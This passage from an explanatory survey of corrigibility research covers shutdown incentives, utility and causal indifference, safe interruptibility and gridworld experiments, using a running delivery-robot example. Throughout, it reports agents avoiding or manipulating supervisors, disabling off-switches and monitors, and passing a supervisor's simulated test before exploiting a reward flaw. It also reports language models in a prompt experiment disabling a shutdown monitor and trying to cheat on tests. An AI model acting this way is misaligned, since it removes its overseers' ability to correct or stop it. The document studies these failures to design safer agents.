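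These experiments all used simulated users, so they cannot show how many real people would reward such behaviour or how strongly. Some settings were also artificial, because the booking tool always failed and harmful choices led to good experiences. In most settings, the same model played both the chatbot and the user, so the chatbot may have exploited quirks of that model that people do not share. The experiments do show that a chatbot can learn through ordinary training to find a small group of users whose ratings reward harm, if some signal identifies them. Williams and colleagues also cite a separate study in which language models learned to mislead human raters about whether their answers were correct.

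### Obedience, vigilance and caution

A person may need more than an obedient agent to stay in control. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, consider a highly capable chatbot trained to maximise the time a person spends talking to it. It could shape the conversation so that the person never tells it to stop. If the person does tell it to stop, it could open a new chat window and carry on. Their criterion for control over shutdown has three conditions:

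- Obedience: if the person asks the agent to shut down, it does, along with any other agents it has created.
- Vigilance: the person asks for shutdown whenever, given what they know, they can expect to be worse off if the agent continues. They may also ask when it is unnecessary.
- Caution: shutting the agent down would do no harm on average, so the person's expected utility after a shutdown is at least zero, the neutral level.

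Without caution, an agent could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. If the delivery robot took control of the lifts and stopping it would trap people inside, even a vigilant supervisor might leave it running.

Together, the three conditions guarantee that the person's expected utility is at least zero. To see why, consider the situations in which the person can expect to be better off with the agent shut down. A vigilant person asks for shutdown in all of them, and an obedient agent complies, so the person does exactly as well as with a shutdown. In every other situation, the person can expect to do at least as well as with a shutdown anyway. Averaging over all situations gives

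expected utility ≥ expected utility if the agent always shuts down ≥ 0

The second inequality is the caution condition. Carey and Everitt also prove that an obedient agent will leave a person who changes their mind at least as well off as a shutdown would, provided that the person remains vigilant.

The criterion does allow the agent to change the person's mood, preferences or instructions about matters other than shutdown, as long as it does enough good to make up for any harm. In Carey and Everitt's example, the agent cures cancer while manipulating someone into giving it more computing power. It may even manipulate a person into being vigilant.

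Requiring vigilance may also allow the agent to keep the supervisor poorly informed, because vigilance depends on what she knows. Suppose half the robot's deliveries benefit her by 10 and half harm her by 4, and shutting it down gives her 0. If the robot hides which are which, she can expect a benefit of 3 per delivery, which is better than shutdown, so she counts as vigilant even if she never stops it. If it told her, she could stop the harmful ones and average 5. Carey and Everitt say that a cautious agent that ensures vigilance cannot avoid shutdown by withholding information, but their definition does not seem to rule out this case. A designer should therefore also specify what the supervisor must be able to see.

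Carey and Everitt propose having the agent maximise its ordinary reward subject to all three conditions. This is difficult because vigilance and caution depend on what is good for the person, and a designer who could specify that would have much less need for commands. Carey and Everitt suggest approximations, such as training the agent to explain the consequences of its plans, having other AI systems debate those plans, and favouring actions with small or reversible effects. The proof requires that vigilance be certain, and none of these methods is known to guarantee it. Causal indifference, which makes an agent ignore its own effect on whether an order comes, removes its reason to mislead the supervisor but gives it no reason to inform her.

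### How well models persuade people

Language models can now persuade people better than human experts can, at least in text conversations. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people. On questions of British policy, AI moved people's agreement 4.6 percentage points further than elite debaters did, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did. In another experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. Canvassers raised the average donation by about 7p and the AI by about 21p.

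Much of the models' advantage seems to come from volume. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 in about 95 seconds. When limited to human speed and length, a model only tied with debaters who had practised against the AI. A designer could impose the same limits on an agent, but its supervisor would still face an agent as persuasive as a top debater. Checking the agent's claims would also help, because inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones and people could hardly tell them apart.

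Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Persuasion may also be much weaker when people have not agreed to a debate. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave some of their 3,160 participants a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. This shifted opinion by 1 percentage point over eight weeks, compared with 21 points for a single openly persuasive conversation. They conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the political risk, because a chatbot cannot force its users into such conversations. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) similarly argues there is no evidence of strong AI persuasion outside studies.

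This is less reassuring for someone who supervises an agent. Her job may require her to listen to it, and the agent only needs to change her mind until it has passed her desk. But she can check the label on a parcel more easily than a voter can check the effects of a policy.

Even a small effect can create an incentive. Suppose the robot obeys every order and gets nothing for stopping, so that an order reduces its return by 10. If talking lowered the probability of an order by 1 percentage point, the robot would gain an average of 0.1 per trip. A drop of 21 points would gain it 2.1. Since talking uses almost no battery power, the robot would have reason to do it in either case. The persuasion studies do not show that a robot could achieve such reductions, and they tested models that had been told to persuade people. The experiments with simulated users, however, show that training can teach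 manipulation without anyone asking for it.

### Who gives the rating, and when

Ratings from the agent's own users are cheap and reflect what those users wanted. But the agent may have a lot of information about the person rating it, and that person may not see what it did. Paid raters who read the conversation afterwards cost more, but Williams and colleagues note that the model usually has no information about the individual who will rate it. That limits it to tricks that work on raters on average. This protection weakens if the raters talk to the model themselves.

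What the agent said can still mislead a separate rater. In the delivery robot example, a reviewer could watch the lobby camera's video without sound and check the parcel's label, so that she never hears the medicine story. This takes another person's time, and she may misjudge an order if the reason for it was in the conversation she couldn't hear.

Timing also affects whether the agent can influence its instructions. Armstrong and colleagues imagine telling an agent to maximise a reward function written on a piece of paper in an envelope. If somebody wrote the function an hour ago, the agent cannot influence it. If the instruction refers to whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, the agent can write its own reward function and put it inside. If the instruction refers to what somebody would have written had nobody switched the agent on, the agent can still put its own note in the envelope,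 but doing so doesn't change the reward function it was told to maximise. The better agent in the grid world similarly treated as correct the answer it would have heard by going straight to the mother.

If the reward is fixed in advance, people cannot correct it later. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while the agent runs. This seriously limits a designer who wants the agent to take commands, since the supervisor must be able to respond to things nobody foresaw. The designer can fix the bonus for each kind of order beforehand, but cannot fix which orders the supervisor will give.

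Using the order she would have given without the robot's influence avoids this problem, but someone has to estimate that order. For a rough estimate, a second supervisor whom the robot cannot reach could decide from the camera and the label alone on a random tenth of trips. Comparing her decisions with the first supervisor's would show whether the robot's talk was changing the orders. The comparison would not remove the robot's incentive to influence the first supervisor unless the reward also depended on the second supervisor's decisions.

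A rating can also come too early. A user who rates a chatbot right after it falsely confirms a hotel booking may not learn the truth until she arrives at the hotel. Delaying the rating until the facts are known would expose that lie, and would expose the medicine story once somebody opened the parcel. But the agent must not be able to reach the rater in the meantime, or the delay gives it more time to influence her. Waiting also slows learning. If ratings take a day and the robot makes 50 deliveries a day, it may repeat a mistake 50 times before the first bad rating arrives.

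## Compensating the agent so that it does not matter whether a command comes

A fixed bonus for stopping matches only one parcel value. With a bonus of 10 and a parcel worth 14, the delivery robot averages 12 by going through the lobby and 13 by taking the back route, so it avoids the supervisor. The balance can also shift while an agent is running. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that starts out indifferent to its shutdown button, then wins the lottery and has a reason to stop anyone from pressing it.

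Utility indifference replaces the fixed bonus with a payment that changes with the agent's prospects, so that the agent expects the same return whether or not the command comes. Stuart Armstrong proposed the idea in a 2010 technical report. According to the article *Utility indifference* on Arbital, a website about AI safety, this was the first technical proposal for solving any part of the corrigibility problem.

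### Calculating the payment

Soares and colleagues analyse a version for their shutdown-button model. For each first action a that the agent could take, the designer does the following:

1. Estimate the agent's return from its normal task if nobody presses the button.
2. Estimate its return from obeying if somebody does press it, before any payment.
3. If somebody presses the button, pay the agent the first figure minus the second.

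In symbols, the payment is

f(a) = E[U_N | no press; a] − E[U_S | press; a]

As before, U_N is the utility of the normal task and U_S rewards shutting down. The first term compensates the agent for what it loses by stopping, so it has no reason to prevent a button press. The second term removes what the agent gains by shutting down, so it has no reason to cause a press either.

Suppose handing over the parcel uses battery power worth 1. For a parcel worth 14, the compensation is 14 − (−1) = 15, so the robot ends up with 14 whether or not the supervisor stops it. For a parcel worth 2, the compensation is 3.

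The payment also adjusts to the difficulty of the orders. Suppose again that the parcel is worth 10, and that obeying yields −1 for an easy order and −6 for a hard one. In the middle of the lobby, where half the orders are hard, obeying yields −3.5 on average, so the payment is 13.5. Beside the desk, where every order is easy, the payment is 11. The robot therefore averages 10 after an order in either place. With a fixed bonus of 13.5, it would gain by waiting at the desk.

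The definition isn't circular, even though the return from obeying depends on what the agent does after a press, which depends on its utility function, which includes the compensation. The compensation depends only on the first action, so it is already a constant when the agent chooses its second action. Adding the same constant to every option doesn't change which one is best, so the designer can calculate the compensation from what an agent with only U_S would do after a press.

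### What the payment achieves

The same reasoning gives Theorem 3: after a press, the agent acts as if U_S were its only goal, so it shuts down.

Theorem 4 concerns what it does beforehand. After a press, the agent's expected utility is

E[U_S | press; a] + f(a) = E[U_N | no press; a]

which is also its expected utility if nobody presses. Since the two cases have the same value, their probabilities drop out. The agent chooses whichever first action has the highest expected U_N without a press, and gives up none of that utility to change the odds. In terms of the steering rule, the value gap is always zero. With a parcel worth 14, the lobby is worth 14 to the robot and the back route 13, however often the supervisor stops it.

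Theorem 5 restates this in terms of the agent's behaviour. Until the agent observes the button, it acts exactly like one that has only U_N and believes that nobody will press the button. If nobody presses it, the agent continues to act this way.

The formula works only if an order is possible but not certain. If blocking the lobby made an order certain, the first term could not be calculated, because it depends on trips without an order.

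Most agents take many actions, and Soares and colleagues note that the compensation must then have a separate value for every sequence of events up to a command. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, derived such compensation for an agent that switches from one reward function to another partway through a task. At the switch, the agent receives the best return it could still have expected from the old function, minus the return it expects from the new one. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that the agent acts optimally for the old function before the switch and for the new one afterwards.

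In one example, a robot gives wristbands to concert visitors who seem old enough to drink, then moves to the bar and earns a reward of 1 for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband. Half the visitors are old enough. A person checks one visitor in a hundred, and the robot loses 1 if it made a mistake. The robot does best by giving everyone a wristband, which earns an average of 0.99 per visitor, compared with 0.50 if it gives them only to people who look old enough. If it receives the compensating reward when it moves to the bar, extra wristbands earn it nothing, so it gives them only to people who look old enough and still serves anyone with a wristband afterwards.

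An agent that could edit its own reward would lose nothing on average by deleting this compensatory reward. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest subtracting slightly less than the full return from the new reward function, which should make the compensation more stable. But the agent would then gain slightly from the switch, so it would have a small reason to bring the switch about if it could.

### Managing the news

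An agent that acts as if nobody will press its shutdown button can make strange choices. Soares and colleagues describe a coin toss worth 10 to the agent on heads and nothing on tails. The agent can watch the toss, or it can build a small arm that presses the button if the coin lands tails.

If the agent watches, the coin lands heads in half the cases without a press, so watching is worth 5. If it builds the arm, the coin lands heads in every case without a press. This raises the first term of the payment to 10, so the agent also expects 10 after tails. Building the arm is therefore worth 10, although the coin still lands tails half the time. Theorem 4 doesn't rule this out, because the arm raises the expected return in the cases without a press.

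Conversely, if an arm already pressed the button on heads, the agent would gain by removing it. An agent that could not reach its button might commit itself to doing something destructive whenever events went badly, so that people would press the button for it.

The delivery robot could do something similar without building anything. Suppose it can choose between a parcel worth 10 and another that is worth 14 if the address is right but nothing if it is wrong, which happens half the time. The supervisor stops every parcel with a wrong address. The second parcel is worth only 7 on average, but the robot chooses it because it gets 14 either way. If the address is right, the delivery yields 14, and if the supervisor stops the trip, the compensation brings the robot's reward up to 14.

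A designer can reduce this problem by calculating the payment from everything known when the command arrives, as Armstrong and O'Rourke do. Once the coin has landed tails, the agent has nothing left to lose, so the payment is zero and the arm is worth no more than watching. Similarly, the robot should get no compensation for losing a delivery to a wrong address. But this requires knowing why the supervisor stopped it, and if she gives no reason, the payment may still be too high.

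### No reason to stay able to obey

Theorem 6 describes a more serious failure, in which the agent prefers an action that is even slightly better for the normal task, however much worse it makes a later shutdown. For example, the robot would remove its brakes to save 0.1 in battery power, even if it would then crash when it tried to stop, with a return of −100.

| | Return if no order comes | Return from obeying, before payment | Payment | Return after an order |
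|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the brakes | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Remove the brakes | 10.1 | −100 | 110.1 | 10.1 |

The compensation increases enough to offset the crash, so the robot removes its brakes. It would still try to stop when told to, as Theorem 3 requires, but it would fail. The same applies to anything the agent builds. In Soares and colleagues' example, an agent writes software to control building-site machinery, and will not accept even slight inconvenience to make the machines halt when somebody presses the button.

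Arbital traces the problem to the minus sign in front of the second term, which gives the agent more reward when obeying goes badly. A designer could instead fix that term at the return from stopping with working brakes. Removing the brakes would then leave the robot with −89.9 after an order, so it would keep them. But if the brakes failed by accident, the robot would have a strong reason to avoid the supervisor. Full compensation removes that reason, but it also gives the robot no reason to ask for a stop. Thorstad would allow an agent to ask for one when carrying on would lead to catastrophe.

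An agent that loses nothing by avoiding commands will avoid them for any gain, however small. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, gives an example in which one AI system in ten has a sign error in its reward function. All the systems shut down when told to and are compensated for it. If going around the shutdown button slightly lowers a system's reward, people can stop the faulty ones and average 0.9 per game. If it slightly raises the reward, perhaps because the system can reuse the button's parts, the faulty ones always go around it. Half of those cases lose 50, and people can no longer achieve a positive average.

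The delivery robot would therefore avoid the supervisor if a back route were even slightly quicker than the lobby. However, a small penalty on that route would bring it back to the lobby, whatever the parcel was worth, because there is no value gap for the penalty to outweigh.

### Fixing the command from outside

The coin problem arises because the agent evaluates an action using only cases in which nobody happens to press the button. Under causal indifference, the agent instead considers what would happen if something outside its control determined whether the button was pressed.

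Taylor (2016), in *Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference*, describes this using a three-sided die. On one side, which comes up very rarely, a hidden mechanism stops the button from going down. On another, equally rare, the mechanism pushes it down. Otherwise, the button works normally, but the agent's utility is zero whatever happens. The agent can see whether the button is down but not how the die landed. Since its actions matter only when the mechanism controls the button, it gains nothing by pressing or protecting it. Apart from a constant, it maximises

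q · E[U_N | do(no press)] + (1 − q) · E[U_S | do(press)]

Here "do" means that something forces the event from outside, and q is a weight chosen by the designer. With q = 0.5, the arm no longer helps in the coin example. If the mechanism holds the button up, the coin still lands tails half the time, so the agent expects 5 from the toss with or without the arm. The robot also keeps its brakes, because keeping them is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5 and removing them is worth 0.5 × 10.1 − 0.5 × 100 = −44.95.

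Causal indifference therefore restores the incentive to stay able to obey. Carey and Everitt prove that it produces an obedient agent if obedience is possible and the penalty for failing to shut down is large enough. Utility indifference needs a stronger assumption, that any first action the agent finds best will leave it able to obey. Both results also assume that the human overseer remains vigilant.

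The designer has to decide exactly which event to fix. If it is the robot receiving an order, the robot has no reason to stay within earshot. If it is the supervisor giving an order, going out of earshot counts as failing to stop. With a penalty of 100 for that failure, the lobby is worth 5 and the back route is worth 0.5 × 9 − 0.5 × 100 = −45.5. The designer would have to apply this rule only at certain times, such as when the robot is due to pass the supervisor's desk, or the robot would never go out of earshot.

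Taylor identifies two remaining faults. First, the agent makes bad bets because it treats the button as unrelated to what people intend. With equal weights, it would act as if a press had a probability of one half even when somebody's hand was already on the button. Second, it prepares for cases in which people press the button and nothing happens. They would then try to stop it by other means, so the agent has a reason to prevent this, for example by manipulating them. The delivery robot might stay out of the supervisor's reach so that she couldn't grab it if it failed to respond.

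Causal indifference also gives the agent no reason to keep people informed. Suppose that telling the supervisor about a doubtful address takes time worth 0.1. The information could only change her order, which the calculation holds fixed, so the robot says nothing. Carey and Everitt give an example in which manipulating a person brings the agent a small direct reward. Under both kinds of indifference, the agent manipulates the person, who sometimes fails to request a shutdown when it is needed. The person's average utility is −0.25, compared with zero if the agent had shut down.

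### Path-specific objectives

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) extends this approach from a button to any "delicate" part of the world, meaning one that is easy to manipulate and hard to write a reward for, such as a person's beliefs. The agent maximises the return it would get if the delicate part had the value it would take under some default action, while everything else responded to the agent's actual behaviour.

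They illustrate this with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns a reward of 1 and the short way earns 10, but a person is blocking the short way. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short way. The path-specific agent calculates its return as if the person were still on the path, so pushing gains it nothing and it goes the long way. If the person falls into the river for some other reason, it takes the short way.

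For the delivery robot, the delicate part could be the supervisor's opinion of the parcel. The designer can fill in this opinion in three ways:

- Simulate what she would think if the robot followed a trusted default policy, such as going through the lobby in silence.
- Use a rule for how her opinion usually changes.
- Keep the opinion she had at the start.

Under any of these, falsely announcing urgent medicine gains the robot nothing, because the calculation ignores the effect of the lie.

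An agent with no incentive to cause an effect may still cause it. Farquhar and colleagues tested their method on a simulated recommendation system whose users became more interested in whatever it showed them. The method slowed the change in users' tastes without a meaningful loss of accuracy, and added less than 15 per cent to training time. But tastes still drifted, and even random recommendations shifted them somewhat. The method makes an agent safe only if its unintended effects on the delicate part are unlikely to do harm, a condition the paper calls stability. For example, a robot that waits in front of the supervisor's window because it is the nearest free space still blocks her view, even if it has no incentive to do so.

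### Estimates and errors

Utility indifference requires estimating the return from carrying on and the return from obeying in every situation where a command might arrive. An error in either estimate creates a value gap of the same size. In the original example, where a detour reduces the return by 1 and changes the probability of an order by 0.5, the robot takes the detour only if the gap exceeds 2. For a parcel worth 14, a 15 per cent error in the estimated return from carrying on is 2.1, so the robot avoids orders if the estimate is too low and provokes them if it is too high. For a parcel worth 100, the error must stay within 2 per cent.

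Errors that vary from place to place can do harm even if they average to zero. If the compensation is accurate in the lobby but 5 too high beside the lifts, the robot gains by getting the supervisor to stop it beside the lifts.

Armstrong and O'Rourke stress that the designer must calculate the payment from the agent's own estimates, even where these are wrong. If the robot expects a parcel to earn 14 but the designer expects 10, a payment of 10 looks too small to the robot and it takes the back route. One solution is to use a critic, a learned model that predicts returns, and update it along with the policy. The designer must then ensure that the agent cannot raise its payments by distorting the critic.

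The methods also need different data. For utility indifference, the designer can estimate the return from carrying on by averaging over trips on which no order came. Causal indifference also requires knowing what would have happened on the trips that the supervisor wanted to stop. Blocking her orders at random would provide this information but would sometimes block an emergency stop, so a simulator is a better place to collect it.

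Path-specific objectives are even harder to apply. Farquhar and colleagues note that, for effects lasting more than one step, experiments alone cannot determine the quantities needed, so the designer must rely on a simulator or on further assumptions. Someone also has to draw the causal diagram, measure things such as beliefs, and decide what counts as delicate.

### Rewarding the agent as if it had refused

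Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, avoids estimating the return from obeying. The agent can refuse any command at no cost, and each action includes a choice to accept or refuse. A critic predicts the long-term return of the action if the agent refuses. The agent's reward is this prediction, plus a small bonus δ if it chooses to accept:

reward = Q(s, a, refuse) + δ if the agent accepts

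The agent receives this reward when it chooses the action, and it ignores all later rewards. For a parcel worth 14 and a bonus of 0.5, going through the lobby and accepting orders earns 14.5, compared with 13.5 for the back route. A robot that could refuse orders would have no reason to avoid them, so the prediction is higher for the lobby. Any positive bonus then makes accepting orders better than refusing them, because the prediction is the same for both choices. An error in the critic can therefore make the robot choose the wrong route, but it can't make refusing more attractive than accepting.

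Even with this method, a robot that could save 0.1 by removing its brakes would remove them, because the prediction assumes that it will never need to stop. Hudson adds a large penalty for creating other agents that resist correction, but this requires a list of the actions that create such agents. The critic also needs to learn what happens when the agent refuses, so some commands must have no effect during training.

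Hudson tested the method in two grid worlds. In the first, an agent had to pass one tile that could send a legitimate shutdown command and another that could shut it down without authority. The agent was supposed to disable only the second tile. Agents trained with the new reward usually did this, while those trained with ordinary rewards, with bonuses for accepting commands, or with forced obedience almost never did.

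In the second, agents earned reward for picking fruit, but picking unripe fruit under supervision triggered an update that made them stop picking it. The new reward produced behaviour closest to what Hudson intended. A large bonus for updates did nearly as well, but agents trained with it often ignored ripe fruit beside them and went after supervised fruit to get the update. These agents learned to provoke updates because they were trained with the kind of fixed bonus that compensation is meant to replace.

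Hudson also tried the idea on three large language models, but only by describing the goal in a prompt. The models had to write code for tests that they could pass only by cheating, and were told that a monitor would shut them down if their reasoning showed an intention to cheat. When told that their goal was to pass and that they could disable the monitor, they disabled it 73 per cent of the time. When the prompt described the transformed goal instead, they disabled it 1 per cent of the time. They still tried to cheat in about 92 per cent of cases, and the monitor caught nearly all of these attempts.

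The experiment did not include a prompt that simply told the models to leave the monitor alone, so the particular form of the goal may have contributed little to the improvement. It also involved no training, so it cannot show whether a large model would learn the same behaviour from a reward. Hudson expects training to make the behaviour more robust, but leaves testing this to future experiments.

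## Keeping overrides out of what the agent learns

A designer can also stop rewarding obedience. Suppose the supervisor has a switch that makes the delivery robot hand over its parcel, and the reward contains no bonus or penalty for what happens then. Her orders always take effect because the override bypasses the robot's policy. But each order still loses the robot a delivery reward of 10, so it receives an average of 5 through the lobby and 9 by the back route. Some training algorithms leave this loss out of their calculations, so whether the robot learns to take the back route depends on the algorithm.

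### Safe interruptibility

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes inside a warehouse and 1 for the more important job of carrying in a box from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, and the robot earns nothing. These interruptions give the robot more reason to stay indoors, although nobody meant to change its task.

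Their solution starts with the way the person intervenes. Carrying the robot inside is an event in its environment, like the rain. If a mechanism replaces the robot's actions instead, the robot's experience is the same as if it had chosen those actions itself. Three things define such a mechanism: a function I that gives the probability that a situation calls for an interruption, a policy π_INT that the robot follows during one, and a cap θ on the probability that the call takes effect. If π is the policy the robot has learned, its actual behaviour follows

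θI·π_INT + (1 − θI)·π

An agent is safely interruptible if its policy π still approaches the one that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again, even as θ, the probability that an interruption takes effect, rises towards 1. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends the idea to several agents that learn together. Like an agent given compensating rewards, a safely interruptible agent acts as if no command will come, but nobody has to calculate the compensation.

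### Q-learning and Sarsa

Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard algorithms that keep a table of values. Each entry Q(s, a) estimates the return from taking action a in state s. After every step, the algorithm moves the entry for that step towards a target:

Q-learning: reward + γ × (highest value of any action in the next state)

Sarsa: reward + γ × (value of the action actually taken in the next state)

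In the lobby, the robot can roll on, which earns 10, or hand over the parcel, which earns 0. On half its trips, the supervisor's switch replaces the first action with the second. Both algorithms learn the correct values for these two actions, but they value the route to the lobby differently. Q-learning values it at 10, the value of the better action, and so prefers it to the back route, which is worth 9. Sarsa averages over the actions taken, including those the switch imposed, so it values the lobby route at 5 and takes the back route.

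Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and standard Sarsa is not. In their counterexample for Sarsa, which uses a discount factor of 0.5, an agent can earn 1 at every step by entering a state where interruptions happen, or 0.9 at every step by staying out. Without interruptions, entering is worth 2 and staying out 1.8. If interruptions take effect at least half the time, entering is worth no more than 1.75, so Sarsa learns to stay out.

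A small change fixes Sarsa. The modified version, Safe Sarsa, computes its target using an action drawn from the agent's own policy, even if the agent took a different action. The delivery robot would then value the lobby at 10, as it does under Q-learning.

The back route would still earn the robot more, but Q-learning doesn't account for this because it estimates what the robot could earn if it always controlled its own actions. The robot therefore doesn't learn to avoid the supervisor, but it also learns nothing from being stopped. It will try to deliver the next parcel with a wrong address too, and she will have to stop it again. It also has no reason to keep the switch working and, as with compensation, would disable it to save a little battery power.

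### Modified-action decision processes

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, generalise this result. They add one function to the usual description of a task, P_A(a | π, s), which gives the probability that action a happens in state s when the agent's policy is π. They call the result a modified-action Markov decision process. For the robot in the lobby,

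P_A(hand over | π, lobby) = 0.5 + 0.5 × π(hand over | lobby)

The function can depend on the agent's whole policy as well as the action it is about to take. It can therefore describe a supervisor who tests the policy in a simulator before letting the agent continue, or one who inspects the activity inside the agent's neural network. It can also describe the effects of worn motors and random exploration.

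An agent can reduce such modifications in two ways. It can seek states where they are less restrictive, as the robot does by taking the back stairs or disabling the switch. Langlois and Everitt call the incentive to do this an adversarial state incentive. The agent can also adopt a policy that doesn't trigger modifications, such as one that behaves well whenever the supervisor tests it in the simulator. They call the incentive to do this an adversarial policy incentive. Closing the back stairs would prevent only the first kind of avoidance.

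They then compare four objectives that lead to the same behaviour in an ordinary task, but not when something can modify the agent's actions.

| Objective | Example | State incentive | Policy incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward maximisation: find the policy with the highest total reward | Evolution strategies | Yes | Yes |
| Bellman optimality: value the next state by its best action | Q-learning | No | No |
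| Virtual policy value: value it by the action the policy would choose | Virtual Sarsa, the same idea as Safe Sarsa | No | No |
| Empirical policy value: value it by the action that happens | Empirical Sarsa, the standard kind | Yes | No |

The equations for Bellman optimality and virtual policy value do not contain P_A, so their solutions are the best policies for the unmodified task, no matter how the supervisor intervenes. Empirical Sarsa accounts for modifications to later actions but not to the current one, so it has only a state incentive.

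Whether an algorithm ignores overrides depends on which next action it uses in its target. Earlier work had attributed the difference between Q-learning and standard Sarsa to Q-learning being off-policy, meaning that it can learn the best policy while following another. But Virtual Sarsa also ignores overrides, and like standard Sarsa it isn't off-policy.

Empirical Sarsa may also never converge. In one example, a supervisor replaces an action only if the policy is certain to choose it. The action looks best while the agent sometimes chooses another, but looks bad once the agent always chooses it, so no policy is consistent with the action values it produces.

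### Simulation or reality

Langlois and Everitt tested the algorithms on a task with a flaw in its reward. The agent first chooses between simulation and reality, and one time in ten it gets the one it didn't choose. It then either completes the task properly, which earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, or exploits the flaw, which earns 1 in simulation and 3 in reality. Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor runs its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent gets −3.

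For each algorithm, all 100 training runs of 10 million steps ended with the same policy. The average rewards in the table follow from the rules of the task.

| Algorithm | First choice | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploit | Tries to exploit, supervisor aborts | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploit | Tries to exploit, supervisor aborts | 0.6 |
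| Evolution strategy | Reality | Complete | Exploit | 2.7 |

An honest agent that chose reality and always completed the task would earn an average reward of 1.8. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa started out close to this policy and then switched to one that earned far less, because they valued exploiting the flaw in reality at 3 and ignored the supervisor. Empirical Sarsa learned that reality usually ended in an abort, so it stayed in the simulation, but it did not learn that its own behaviour there caused the aborts.

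The evolution strategy tries many slightly different policies and moves towards those with the highest total reward. It needed far more training than the others, but it found the policy that passes the supervisor's test and then, in reality, exploits the flaw. This deception earns more than the alternatives, although no rule in the task rewards it directly.

Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa may be preferable despite their low rewards, because they make the flaw obvious to the supervisor. This is convincing if somebody is watching and can correct the reward, but an agent that keeps trying to exploit the flaw will succeed the first time an override fails.

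### The off switch and the whisky

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents two small mazes, built as safety tests, that show what can go wrong when an agent's learning ignores overrides in this way.

In the first, an agent crosses a warehouse to reach a goal worth 50 points and loses 1 point per step. One cell in a narrow corridor has a 50 per cent chance of holding it in place until the end of the episode, which can last 100 steps. A button slightly out of the way disables this interruption, and the agent should leave it alone. But an agent held in the cell loses more than 100 points, so by the steering rule pressing the button is worth more than 50 points and only makes the path slightly longer.

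In the second, an agent walks towards gold worth 50 and passes a flask of whisky worth 5. If it drinks the whisky, 90 per cent of its later moves are random, and it takes much longer to reach the gold. Here the agent should account for the change to its actions and walk around the flask.

Leike and colleagues trained Rainbow, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network, and A2C, a policy-gradient algorithm. Rainbow ignored the interruptions, while A2C learned to disable them. But Rainbow drank the whisky, whereas a version with Sarsa's update rule learned to avoid it.

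Langlois and Everitt found the same pattern in slightly modified mazes. Agents trained with Q-learning or Virtual Sarsa left the off switch alone and drank the whisky, while those trained with Empirical Sarsa or the evolution strategy disabled the switch and avoided the whisky. Virtual Sarsa's off-switch result was less stable, since individual runs moved back and forth between strategies during training.

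No algorithm got both mazes right, because each one either takes account of changes to its actions or doesn't. The delivery robot would have the same problem if it could take a shortcut down a rough ramp that damages its steering and causes wrong turns. If Q-learning treats those turns as overrides, it will value the ramp as if the robot could still steer perfectly afterwards, and the robot will take the ramp.

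The designer can avoid this by choosing which action the system records. Suppose the robot tries to turn left and its damaged steering takes it right. If the system records "right", Q-learning never connects the failure with the attempt to turn left. If it records "left", the damage becomes part of the environment, and Q-learning learns to avoid the ramp because turning left now often leads to the wrong corridor. The system should therefore record the executed action when the supervisor intervenes and the attempted action when the hardware fails.

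Even a Q-learning agent can learn to avoid overrides if the system records the action it attempted instead of the one carried out. Suppose the robot tries to roll on, but the supervisor's switch makes it hand over the parcel. If the system records "roll on", the value of rolling on falls from 10 to 5, and the robot then takes the back route. Leike and colleagues had to change their code to prevent this, because Rainbow's indifference to interruptions depended on updating the value of the action carried out.

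This method requires the system to identify the cause of every changed action. A signal from the supervisor's switch would identify her overrides, but a jammed wheel and a hand on the robot may produce similar sensor readings. The choice of which action to record is also available only when the change depends on what the policy does in the current state. If a supervisor bases her interventions on tests of the whole policy in a simulator, the designer cannot make them part of the environment by recording a different action.

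### Methods that maximise total reward

Policy search adjusts a whole policy to increase its total reward. If the search compares only policies and their totals, an override affects it only by lowering the totals of some policies. The policy that takes the robot through the lobby averages 5 and the one that uses the back route averages 9, so the search selects the back route. Changing which action the system records makes no difference, because the search doesn't use individual actions. A method that reliably finds the policy with the highest total reward will therefore find any way around the supervisor that raises the total, whether it works through the states the agent visits or through the form of its policy. Langlois and Everitt mention earlier research in which an agent learned to fool a trained filter that was meant to block its dangerous actions.

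Developers commonly train language models with policy-gradient methods, which are designed to increase total reward by making each action more or less likely according to the return that followed it. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether such methods can easily be made safely interruptible.

In a further experiment by Langlois and Everitt, REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, behaved differently from all the other algorithms. The agent had three actions worth 1, 0 and −1, and the environment replaced its choices, favouring the actions its policy made least likely. The evolution strategy learned to put most of its probability on the worst action and averaged 0.55. Q-learning and both kinds of Sarsa always picked the best action and averaged −0.46, while REINFORCE averaged −0.54. A policy-gradient method may therefore fail to maximise total reward when its actions are replaced,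 so the result for policy search does not automatically apply to policy-gradient methods.

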